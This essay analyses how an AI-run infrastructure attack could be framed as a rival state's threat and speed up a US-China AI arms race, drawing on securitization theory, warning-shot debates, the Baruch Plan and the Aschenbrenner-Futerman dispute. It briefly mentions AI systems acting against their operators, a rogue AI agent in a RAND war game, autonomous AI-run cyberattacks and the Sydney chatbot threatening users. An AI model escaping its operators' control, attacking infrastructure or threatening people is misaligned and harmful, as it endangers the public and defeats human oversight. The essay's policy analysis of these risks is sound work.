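# How an AI incident could be treated as a threat from a rival state and speed up an arms race

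## The claim that an AI incident could make governments race

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or in which an AI capability alarms the public or a government. If an incident is frightening enough, officials could present it as a threat from a rival state and respond by building more powerful AI faster, more secretly and less cautiously. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect instead that such an incident would make governments careful, which is also possible.

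Suppose the power fails across a region of several million people. Engineers find an intruder in the utilities' control systems, and within days they establish that an AI system ran most of the intrusion itself, choosing targets and writing its own attack code. Nobody knows who started it, or whether anyone did. Over the following months, the government might conclude that such systems are advancing faster than anyone's ability to control them, and agree with its main rival to limit how powerful a system either country may build. Or it might conclude that the rival either caused the blackout or will soon be able to cause one like it. In that case, it might start a crash program to build stronger AI first, put the leading AI companies under security rules and classify their research.

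Parts of this story have precedents. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an essay that grades possible incidents by how likely they are to bring restraint, describes a 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. That attack needed no AI. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic partly disrupted an operation in which its own coding agent had carried out most of the attack. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, though nobody has confirmed that AI contributed.

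### The companies and the two countries

The AI systems in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They can write software and analyze documents. When a developer connects them to tools, they can also work as "agents", carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Their ability to find flaws in software can be used to repair a program or to attack it.

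Private companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term that often means a system that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and sees no meaningful regulation of either. At a summit in New Delhi, the computer scientist Stuart Russell also said that company chiefs are in an "arms race" and that governments are failing to keep up (Fortune, 2026).

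Some kind of race therefore exists before any blackout, and the claim is that an incident would speed it up and draw governments further into it. Specialists disagree about how much that would matter. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, discusses, among other questions, whether the greatest danger lies in the competition itself or in the ambiguous period before anyone has AGI.

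### Seven steps from an incident to a greater risk

Spelled out, the claim has seven steps:

1. People notice an AI incident.
2. Officials, companies or commentators tie it to a rival state, or read it as proof of what a rival could soon do.
3. People with authority call it a threat to the nation.
4. The audience whose agreement they need, such as a legislature or the public, accepts this.
5. The government adopts extraordinary measures, which normal politics would not have allowed, and these speed up AI development or hide it.
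6. The rival answers in kind.
7. The risk of catastrophe rises.

The third, fourth and fifth steps draw on securitization theory, an account from international relations of how an issue becomes a matter of survival.

The claim is conditional, because the chain from incident to arms race can break at any step. It can break at the first step if the incident draws little attention. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, the Ukrainian blackout left little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier in the southeastern United States, led to lines at gas stations, panic buying and White House involvement, although the attackers never touched the pipeline's control systems. Disruption of daily life seems to draw more attention than technical sophistication. The chain can also break later, if a government blames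 a rival but spends its money on backup transformers and better network security, which don't speed up AI development.

An exercise at RAND, an American research organization, comes close to testing the second step. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour game in which participants played senior officials on the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water systems and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players did not know who was behind it. They said that if China had launched the attack, it was an act of war and called for an assertive response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent had launched it, they said, the United States would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.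 Players thought the United States could not do both. They also listed measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attack might have compromised.

So the same event can lead experienced people toward confrontation or cooperation, depending on whom they hold responsible. But the evidence is thin. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts and only 17 were current or former officials. They debated military and diplomatic responses to China, so the game provides evidence about the fork at the second step but hardly any about whether a government would start a crash program in AI.

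American officials would have a reason to suspect China early. A hacking group called Volt Typhoon, which the United States links to the Chinese state, has kept access to communications, energy, transportation and water systems. *Red Kraken*, an account of a war game from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes the assessment that the group was preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis. After a real blackout, that history would make an accusation against China plausible, whether or not it was correct.

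For the sixth step, *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* argues from history that moves that look adversarial tend to provoke a counter-move. Its examples are the Soviet Union building a nuclear arsenal after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the two superpowers repeatedly trying to outdo each other in space. A race happened in both cases, so they can't show how often one fails to start, and the Soviet Union had already begun work on a bomb during the war. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a small pilot experiment that hints at a different reaction. In it, 42 people from an online forum's Telegram channel estimated the chances of four cooperative actions between the United States and China. About half of them first imagined being the American president and learning of a Chinese AI breakthrough, which may have raised their estimates. The participants are a poor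 stand-in for two governments, but the result is a reason not to assume that retaliation is automatic.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

Seven plausible steps can add up to an unlikely whole. Take invented numbers and give every step an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the full chain is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21,

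or about one in five. Someone who finds each step likely should still expect the chain to break somewhere. One weak link matters a great deal: if the audience accepts the claim of a national threat only 20 percent of the time, and the other six steps stay at 80, the total drops to about 5 percent.

This multiplication is correct only if each figure is the chance of a step *given* all the steps before it. People who estimate each step separately usually forget that condition, and the error can be large, because the same circumstances can make several steps more likely or less likely together. Suppose relations between the two countries are equally likely to be tense or calm, and people notice the incident 80 percent of the time in either case. Each of the other six steps has a 95 percent chance when relations are tense and a 65 percent chance when they are calm. Every step still averages 80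 percent across the two cases. But all seven steps happen about 59 percent of the time when relations are tense and 6 percent when they are calm, which averages to 32 percent, about 1.5 times the simple product.

Dependence can also lower the total. A blackout that nobody could overlook would draw a thorough investigation, which might discredit a false accusation.

These figures concern a single incident, and there may be many. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson of RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. If there were five independent incidents, each with a 21 percent chance of completing the chain, the probability that at least one would do so is about 69 percent. But the incidents would not be independent, because the public may get used to blackouts and a government that already has a crash program has less room to start another.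 The numbers help show which assumptions affect the result most, but they are not a forecast.

### The hope that warning shots bring caution

The claim runs against a common expectation about warning shots. Here, a warning shot means an AI incident short of catastrophe that *could* prompt action against larger dangers. Some definitions count an incident as a warning shot only if it has the intended effect. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, defined one by its effect on a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers. Under that definition a warning shot cannot fail, and the open question is whether a given incident will turn out to be one.

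If Russell's account is right, at least one person at the top of the industry shares this hope. He told NDTV that a chief executive had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case because "that would get governments to regulate." Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* carries the same story. The account is secondhand, and the unnamed executive was comparing grim scenarios, so it is evidence that some people expect a disaster to bring regulation, but says little about whether they are right. There is now more reason to expect warning shots, at least. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that early arguments about AI safety often assumed a sudden shift from apparent safety to catastrophe, and that this assumption looks weaker now that AI capabilities have proved so uneven.

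Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, doubts that an incident would persuade people by itself. She argues that a warning shot works on people who are already prepared for it. It must provide evidence they already knew would confirm the danger, they must recognize it quickly, and it must point to a next action. She imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power outage, another a bad firmware update, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. Her critics answer that sudden shocks do create opportunities for new policy, and that the release of ChatGPT set off a burst of policymaking, although not much of it lasted. Elmore can accept this, since she argues that people must do the groundwork first.

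An official who has heard for years that the country is in an AI race with China also meets her three conditions for being prepared. The blackout confirms what the official expected, it is easy to recognize as the thing everyone warned about, and the next action, building faster, is obvious.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern goes further in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), arguing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation." Because nothing terrible has happened yet, one person sees a narrow escape where another sees a minor bug that engineers have since patched. People who say they will take a risk seriously after a warning shot are therefore saying only that they will be convinced by whatever turns out to convince them. Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. The threats were empty, and people came to treat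 Sydney as a joke. Similarly, before an industrial accident, staff have often seen a fault many times without consequence and come to treat it as normal. Unlike Sydney's threats, the blackout does real harm and would be harder to dismiss as a joke, but people would still have to decide what it was a warning of.

Much of this skepticism applies equally to the claim that an incident could make governments race and to the hope that it would make them slow down. If the public is confused or amused, governments have little pressure to slow down, but they also have little support for a crash program, so the incident doesn't lead to a race. Nate Soares, a researcher who wants a halt to frontier AI development, argued along these lines in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. He later wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Will there be warning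 shots?* (2025), a page of the book's online supplement, comes closer to describing how an incident could lead to acceleration.

The argument there is that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy mistake that people survive and learn from, so a survivable disaster would almost certainly come from a weaker AI. People could then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, the AI companies might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* applies similar reasoning to a rival state's attack on infrastructure. An adversary would probably strike during a larger crisis, and then "that external rival will absorb the backlash rather than the enabling technology." Both texts come from people who want governments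 to stop frontier AI development now, without waiting for a disaster. Both reason from examples and analogy, and neither shows how often an incident would have this effect.

The historical examples in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement are more mixed than its conclusion. Governments did not ban the riskiest virus research after COVID, even though the virus's disputed origin may have been a laboratory leak. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. The supplement treats Iraq as a precedent of sorts for a harsh response to a minor AI disaster, perhaps even a ban on superintelligence, if people in government have prepared for one. Officials who had prepared a crash AI program could use the same disaster to justify it.

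## Securitization: how an issue becomes a matter of survival

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. For example, before officials can use a blackout to justify a crash AI program, they have to get other people to agree that the nation's survival is at stake. The standard account is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, whose approach is known as the Copenhagen School. Their account covers the third, fourth and fifth steps from an incident to an arms race: the claim of a national threat, its acceptance and the extraordinary measures.

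Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), describes "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, such as making a promise or naming a ship. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. The claim works the same way whether or not the official is right about the danger.

### Who speaks, for whom and to whom

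A week after the blackout, the president might say on television that China has AI that can switch off American cities, that the United States will not survive as an independent power unless it builds stronger AI first, and that there is no time for the usual procedures.

In securitization theory, the president is the securitizing actor, the person who presents the issue as a threat. The nation is the referent object, meaning whatever the speaker says needs protection. (A speaker can also name humanity as the referent object, which leads to different politics.) Chinese AI is the existential threat, and the audience is the people whose agreement the president needs, perhaps Congress or the public. As an extraordinary measure, the president might order AI companies to pool their chips in a secret government project, without the hearings and lawsuits the order would usually face.

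Wæver describes an existential threat as one that could undercut the political order itself, making all other questions irrelevant if the state fails to deal with it. Anyone who accepts that an issue fits this description has grounds for putting it ahead of cost, privacy or careful testing. Wertman and Kaunert (2023) call "existential threat" a code name of sorts for a danger so severe that it both requires and justifies extraordinary measures.

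Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde list three conditions that help such a speech succeed. It should follow the usual plot of a security argument, with a deadly threat, a point of no return and a way out. The speaker needs authority with the audience. The alleged threat should resemble things people already associate with danger, such as tanks at a border. The president's speech does well on all three, partly because the United States has already accused Chinese hackers of keeping access to power and water systems.

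Wæver points out, however, that a speaker who declares an issue a matter of survival risks a wider loss of authority if the declaration fails. A president who demands emergency powers after a blackout and is refused looks weaker than one who only asked for spare transformers. This gives cautious officials a reason not to make such declarations.

### One intrusion, three descriptions

The president did not have to describe the blackout as an attack on the nation. Investigators still can't say who started the intrusion, and what they do know fits at least three descriptions:

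| Description | Who or what is to blame | What needs protection | Measures that become acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering fault | Flaws in the utilities' software and in the AI system's safeguards | Reliable electricity | Repairs, a public investigation, new safety standards, withdrawal of the AI model |
| Crime | The person or group who launched the system | The victims and the rule of law | Search warrants, arrests, extradition requests, lawsuits |
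| Attack on the nation | A hostile state | The country's independence | Retaliation, secrecy, emergency control of AI companies, a crash program |

The descriptions can all be true at once, since an attacker can commit a crime by exploiting a fault. But they put different institutions in charge, and the same fact can support opposite policies. Investigators should publish the details of a fault so that other utilities can fix the same weakness, but publishing the details of an attack could help the enemy. An AI system did most of the work, which is a reason to restrict such systems if the blackout is described as a fault, and to build better ones if it is described as an attack.

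A control failure, in which an AI system acts against the intent of the people running it, is harder to describe as an attack. Wæver noticed a similar difficulty with environmental problems. Ideas about security developed around one state trying to force its will on another, but nobody pollutes in order to override a country's sovereignty. He also relays a warning that security language encourages people to think in terms of "us" and "them," and to look abroad for threats when they are contributing to the problem themselves. If an American AI system escaped its American operators, there would be no foreign enemy. To present the incident as part of a national rivalry, officials would have to suspect foreign involvement or argue that a rival could soon do the same thing on purpose.

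### Telling an attempt from a success

A securitizing move is a speaker's attempt to present an issue as a threat to survival. The president's speech is a securitizing move even if the public rejects its claim. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) mentions a real example from 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of AGI. The recommendation by itself does not show that Congress agreed.

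Securitization succeeds only if the audience accepts the argument, and the 1998 book sets a fairly low bar for acceptance. The argument has to resonate enough with the audience that emergency measures *become possible*, but the government doesn't have to adopt them. So the audience could accept the president's claim and the process could still stop at the next step, for instance because the crash program proved too expensive.

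Resonance is difficult to observe. In *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) discuss a proposal to treat policy change as the sign of success, and object that policies change by degrees. It is also hard to say which changes lie outside normal politics. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of AI models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider this compatible with normal politics because drug makers and airlines face similar rules. They think a government would probably need to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above some level of capability.

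To judge whether the president's move succeeded, an observer would have to compare what the government did after the blackout with what it would have done without the claim of a threat to survival. It would be strong evidence of success if members of Congress who had opposed government control of AI companies changed their votes and cited the blackout as their reason, or if they skipped hearings they would normally hold. If Congress bargained for months and then paid for stronger defenses on the power grid, the move would have failed despite the spending. If the crash program was already in a draft budget before the blackout, the speech may have changed very little.

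### Emergency speeches and office routines

The Copenhagen School emphasizes events like the president's speech, in which a leader asks for permission to break the rules. The Paris School, whose scholars include Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, studies the daily work of police officers, border guards and intelligence officers. In their view, these professionals can make something a security matter through databases, forms and working habits, without anyone announcing an emergency.

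Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka describe several studies in this tradition. Bigo found that security professionals had grouped migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking together, so governments treated them all as security problems and neglected other perspectives, such as social inequality. A study of the European Union's information systems argued that linking separate databases had extended the reach of security agencies and changed how some staff understood their jobs. Basaran showed that governments often use ordinary laws to create seemingly exceptional arrangements, such as airport waiting zones. If she is right, rule-breaking is an unreliable test of whether securitization has happened.

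Suppose nobody gives a speech after the blackout. The energy regulator adds a question about foreign AI models to its license forms. An intelligence agency gets a permanent seat at meetings on AI safety testing. AI companies, which at first needed security clearances only for defense contracts, come to need them for the rest of their research. Reports of AI incidents go into a classified database. Each change is easy to defend, and Congress votes on none of them. Two years later, outside researchers can no longer find out how the most capable models behave.

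A government could reach the fifth step by this route, speeding up AI development or hiding it, while the third and fourth steps leave almost no public trace. Anyone who looked only for emergency laws would miss it. But the route explains secrecy better than speed, because clearances and extra forms tend to slow research down. A crash program needs a great deal of money, and a government is more likely to need a public argument to justify that. Looking at routines also risks finding securitization everywhere, since agencies have many ordinary reasons to change a form. Many scholars combine the two approaches and study both speeches and routines.

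### Treating a danger as a threat or as a risk

Calling something dangerous doesn't have to lead to emergency politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish a threat from a risk, drawing on work by Olaf Corry and by Mark Rhinard and colleagues. Someone who speaks of a *threat* describes direct harm to something valuable and asks for a defense against it, which can justify secrecy and action without the usual limits. Someone who speaks of a *risk* describes conditions that could lead to harm. The appropriate response is precaution, such as adding safety margins and making the endangered system more resilient. In normal politics, people weigh the issue against other goods.

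If officials describe the blackout as a threat, the question becomes how to stop China. If they describe it as a risk, they assume that more AI-run intrusions will come from somebody and look for measures that would help regardless of who is responsible. Utilities could isolate their control systems, and AI developers could limit what an agent may do without human approval. In normal politics, customers and companies would argue over how much more they should pay for a reliable power supply.

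A government can hope to defeat a threat, but it has to keep managing a risk. The language of risk therefore fits better with long-term planning and agreements between rivals, which is why Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer it. They acknowledge, however, that it can create a permanent, diffuse feeling of insecurity and encourage people to police themselves.

Desecuritization is the opposite of securitization. People stop treating an issue as a matter of survival and return it to ordinary politics. Wæver's main example is détente, the easing of tension between the Western and Soviet blocs. Communist governments in Eastern Europe regarded almost any contact between their societies and the West as a danger to the regime. West Germany under Willy Brandt tried to reassure them by accepting the existing order for the time being, which removed some of their excuses for repression. The aim, in Wæver's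 phrase, was "less security, more politics!" He thinks this policy softened the regimes, so that when the crisis came in 1989, the ruling elites had lost confidence in their own calls to restore order. He doesn't claim that it directly brought the regimes down.

Desecuritization therefore doesn't require anyone to believe a danger has gone away. After the blackout, the government could keep repairing the grid and investigating China while returning decisions about AI companies to public hearings. Wæver generally favors desecuritization because he thinks security language lets powerful people take control of an issue.

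### Criticisms of the theory

Critics most often complain that the theory makes success depend on the audience but hardly explains who the audience is. Wertman and Kaunert, in *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, call this the main part of the theory that still needs development. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka warn that researchers will struggle to show that one explanation of a case is better than another as long as the signs of audience acceptance are so vague. Wæver himself has conceded that "audience" needs a better definition. Stritzel (2007) finds a deeper tension in the Copenhagen School's work, which sometimes implies that saying "security" is enough and sometimes that everything depends on how speaker and audience interact.

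Later work has fixed some of these problems. Mark Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, in which different arguments persuade. Paul Roe separates moral support from formal support, such as a vote by the legislature. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the British prime minister Tony Blair failed to win over the public but got Parliament's agreement, which was enough to go to war. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka advise researchers to look for the "enabling audience," the one that gives the speaker the power to act. After a blackout, if emergency laws already allow the president to direct AI companies, this audience may consist of a few lawyers and senior officials, and polls showing a skeptical public would be a poor guide to what happens next.

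The evidence also comes mostly from cases in which securitization succeeded, as Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka note. These cases can show how an audience comes to accept a claim, but not how often audiences refuse, and that rate is needed to estimate the strength of the fourth step.

Another criticism is that the theory neglects how dangerous a thing really is. Wæver wrote that, by definition, "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so." On that view, a leader who warns of a real invasion and a leader who invents one are doing the same thing. Defenders can reply that the theory explains why people treat something as a threat, and that other evidence has to settle whether they are right. This is reasonable as long as people remember to look at that evidence. China might really have caused the blackout, and calling the president's response securitization does not accuse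 the president of lying. Showing that the president exaggerated would take separate evidence about China's part in the intrusion and its AI capabilities. Even so, the theory can't entirely ignore whether a danger is real, because that affects what people will believe, and several million people without power are easier to persuade than people who have only read about a hypothetical attack.

Some scholars also dispute that securitization is usually bad. Rita Floyd argues, by analogy with just war theory, that it can be morally justified. Roughly, the threat has to be real and existential, whatever is being protected has to deserve it, and the measures have to suit the threat. By these standards, a two-week order to disconnect data centers that the intruding AI was using might be justified. A crash program to build more powerful AI is harder to defend, because it's not clear that it would keep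 the power on.

Citizens can use Floyd's conditions to criticize one emergency measure without opposing all such measures. The conditions are hard to apply in time, because much of the evidence about a cyberattack is secret and the officials who hold it may be the same people who want the new powers. Wæver argues that the people in charge can easily use security claims for their own purposes, and that this is hard to avoid.

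### Who makes these claims about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, of the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, examined 25 "speech acts" about AI, mostly American documents and statements from 2024 or earlier. Their article appeared in a journal of the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia. They chose texts by people or bodies with formal authority or recognized expertise: government documents, statements by scientists and think tanks, and articles from CNN and *The New York Times*. Using text-analysis software, they labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation," then counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once.

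Government texts fell mainly into two styles, which match the distinction between threat and risk. Biden's 2023 executive order was mostly about risk, with "regulation" making up 20.3 percent of its codes and "militarization" 1.6 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.3 percent and "militarization" 10.7 percent. That report mentioned China 696 times. Two of the 25 texts contained no security argument.

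The purpose of each institution may explain the difference, since a national security commission exists to look for threats to national security. The party in power may matter too. Most of the threat-based documents came from Donald Trump's first term, and more of the risk-based ones came from Biden's. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider this pattern inconclusive, and one of Trump's 2020 orders was closer to the language of risk.

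Scientists and technical organizations more often spoke of dangers to humanity as a whole. Leopold Aschenbrenner was an exception, and his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* presents the United States as representing a "free world" under threat from China. He had worked at OpenAI and founded an AI investment firm, so he had a professional interest in the subject.

The study shows that both styles exist, but not how common they are in American politics. The sample is small, with 25 hand-picked texts, and a long government report adds far more to the totals than a one-sentence statement. The classification also takes judgment. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence call for the world to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI" as threat-based because it invokes extinction and compares AI with nuclear war, even though it names no adversary. Above all, they analyzed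 what speakers said, not how audiences responded, so they can't show which securitizing moves succeeded.

AI companies also make these moves. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes how the leading companies' public messaging shifted over the preceding two years, from presenting AI as a project for the benefit of all humanity toward presenting it as a contest between nations. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned that if China took the lead, it would develop new cyberweapons and force foreign companies to share user data. In an article for *The Washington Post*, he also called for massive investment in AI infrastructure through partnerships between government and business, from which OpenAI could expect to gain. Werner observes that Altman's "we" seemed to mean both himself and the United States.

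She suggests several commercial motives, including escaping unwanted regulation and gaining an advantage over domestic competitors. She also thinks talk of competition with China is nearly the only way to win bipartisan support in the US for large government spending. Her article is an opinion piece that infers motives from public statements and from who would benefit. She grants that early writings by Altman and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, show a sincere belief that AI is a winner-take-all contest. Whether or not a chief executive is sincere, he can't declare an emergency himself, so the company needs officials to accept the argument and repeat it with the authority of the state.

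This is a gamble for the companies, because if an AI model is vital to the nation's survival, the government has a reason to take control of it. Werner recalls that during the Manhattan Project and the Cold War, many American physicists had to cooperate or step aside. Chinese leaders also hear the claim that whoever falls behind in AI will live permanently under the winner's power. If they accept it, she argues, they have good reason to speed up their own work or try to stop everyone else's.

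## Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

After the blackout, the president could instead have said that nobody knows how to control AI systems that choose targets and write their own attack code, that these systems endanger every country, and that the United States is inviting China to talks on limiting them. The president would still be claiming a threat to survival and asking for extraordinary measures, since countries don't normally let foreign inspectors into their companies' data centers. But the president would be presenting humanity as the referent object and the technology as the danger.

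Securitization theorists call this macrosecuritization, or securitization whose referent object is larger than a state. Buzan and Wæver set out the idea in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). Their school had concentrated on a middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups treat each other as friends or enemies. Most securitization happens there because states easily see each other as threats, while a speaker who wants to protect the whole world has trouble persuading an audience. Buzan and Wæver wanted to explain the claims that do succeed above that level and how those claims organize smaller rivalries, as the Cold War did in many regions.

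The Cold War also shows that a group can be larger than a state without including everyone. Each bloc claimed to defend a way of life shared by many countries and regarded the other bloc as the danger. This report uses "macrosecuritization" only for claims about humanity. In national securitization, the nation is the referent object and the threat is usually a rival.

### Sears's theory of failure

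Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, studied why states so often fail to act on dangers to all of humanity. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) warned that treating such dangers as matters of national security could make them worse. He developed this idea into a theory in his dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, which he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023).

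Sears considered ten attempts at macrosecuritization. He counted four as at least partial successes: nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter (the theory that smoke from burning cities would cool the planet after a nuclear war). The other six were international control of atomic energy, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI, the "climate emergency" and biodiversity loss. He studied three of the ten in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

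He judged an attempt by what states did about the danger, so a moving speech or a signed declaration was not enough for success. An attempt fails when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard calls an issue an existential threat to humanity and proposes a way to survive it, but states do not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger."

In his view, great powers decide the outcome because they hold most of the dangerous capabilities and no world government can identify a threat on behalf of humanity and act on it. If 190 countries gave up a weapon and one great power kept building it, the danger would remain, and nobody could easily force that country to stop. The dissertation's abstract, reprinted in the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, lists three influences on whether great powers agree: the stability of the distribution of power, the strength and aims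 of the domestic groups on each side of the argument, and leaders' beliefs about the threat. When these favor national securitization, each great power comes to fear its rival more than the danger they share.

### The Baruch Plan

Among past failures, the attempt to put atomic energy under international control most resembles a proposed agreement on AI. In March 1946, a group of American officials and scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. They thought inspections alone would fail, because if countries could keep such plants by promising to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to prove what each one was for. Under the proposal, only the authority could own these plants, so any plant in national hands would be evidence of cheating.

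President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14. Lewis-Jones's *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* opens with Baruch's statement that the delegates had come to choose between "the quick and the dead," where "quick" means living. Baruch had added a demand for swift punishment of violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working.

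The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later by proposing the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. The Soviet government also refused to give up its veto, which protected it in an organization where most members sided with the United States. It objected that the authority would interfere in the Soviet economy. Inspections would also have revealed the location of Soviet industry to the United States, which already had the bomb.

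American actions gave Moscow further reasons for doubt. The United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll on July 1, during the talks. A month later, Truman signed a law that sharply restricted the sharing of nuclear information, even with allies. On December 30, the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council, and the plan never took effect. In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

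Sears argues that national securitization defeated an early attempt to protect humanity. Baruch's speech was about human survival, but each government judged the details of his proposal by how they would affect its own power. *Splitting the Atom and Uniting the World* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, describes how many American atomic scientists took the language of survival further, campaigning from 1945 to 1949 for a world government guided by scientific expertise.

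The dispute over order suggests a different explanation, because each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Two governments that sincerely feared for humanity could have reached the same deadlock, since whichever moved first would have been exposed if the other cheated. Some historians put more weight on Baruch's additions, especially the loss of the veto, and suspect that he or others in Washington expected a refusal. But the original American proposal also required the Soviet Union to admit foreigners to its most secret industry, so it might have failed even with a more tactful delegate.

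It is also possible that no agreement could have been reached. Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb program in August 1945, ten months before the speech. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears, emphasizes that people did not yet agree on how dangerous the bomb was. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, describes Truman as only half persuaded of the need for international control and says Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely recognized, governments had built their defenses around nuclear weapons and could no longer easily give them up.

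### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should treat superintelligence as a matter of national security and reach it first. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027. Companies could then use huge numbers of AI systems as researchers, which might make years of progress in months and produce superintelligence. Whoever controlled these systems could gain a military advantage large enough to overcome even nuclear deterrents. He also thought AI companies guarded their work so poorly that China could steal it just before they reached superintelligence.

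If these premises are right, a government could hardly leave the matter to private companies. Aschenbrenner expected a government project, and he had a serious argument against relying on a treaty. A state that secretly broke an agreement might need only months to gain a decisive lead. Even a state that preferred to stop would fear that its rival was continuing, which would give both a reason to cheat.

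Aschenbrenner also presented the race as a way to make AI safer. He argued that the United States could not risk slowing down at the most dangerous moment if it led by only one or two months, but that a lead of one or two years would let it take an extra six months to make sure the new systems remained under control. Once China could see that it was going to lose, the United States could offer it a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. He could cite the Baruch Plan as support, since high-minded proposals failed when the rival believed it could still catch up.

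### Futerman's reply

Gideon Futerman, who writes about catastrophic risk, used Sears's theory to argue that *Situational Awareness* was a dangerous piece of writing. His argument has five premises:

1. Governments can treat the same danger as a threat to the nation or to humanity, and the facts alone do not settle which.
2. The two framings lead to conflicting measures.
3. When the national framing has won in the past, states have generally failed to protect humanity.
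4. Aschenbrenner promotes the national framing.
5. Influential experts can help a framing win.

If all five are true, the essay makes the race it predicts more likely, and with it a catastrophe.

To show that facts don't settle the framing, Futerman imagines a coal plant near a border whose pollution kills ten people a year in the neighboring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant, but if a missile from across the border killed five people, it might bomb the launch site. The example shows that the number of deaths doesn't determine what counts as a security matter. The stronger reaction to the missile isn't arbitrary, though, because a missile also reveals an intention to attack, and more may follow.

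The measures conflict most clearly when one side wants secrecy and supremacy and the other wants inspections and mutual limits, but they partly overlap. Protecting AI models from theft helps protect both the nation and humanity, and Futerman supports it, though he thinks ordinary politics could achieve it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which he wrote with Corin Katzke, argues for restraint on grounds of American national security.

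Futerman has good evidence about what Aschenbrenner promotes. He counts 31 mentions of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and six of "humanity." Of seven uses of "existential," three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to everyone. Word counts are crude, but Aschenbrenner also says outright that the United States must win. Aschenbrenner wants to defend the "free world," which is larger than a single state, but Futerman replies that defending it against China would look much the same in practice as defending the United States.

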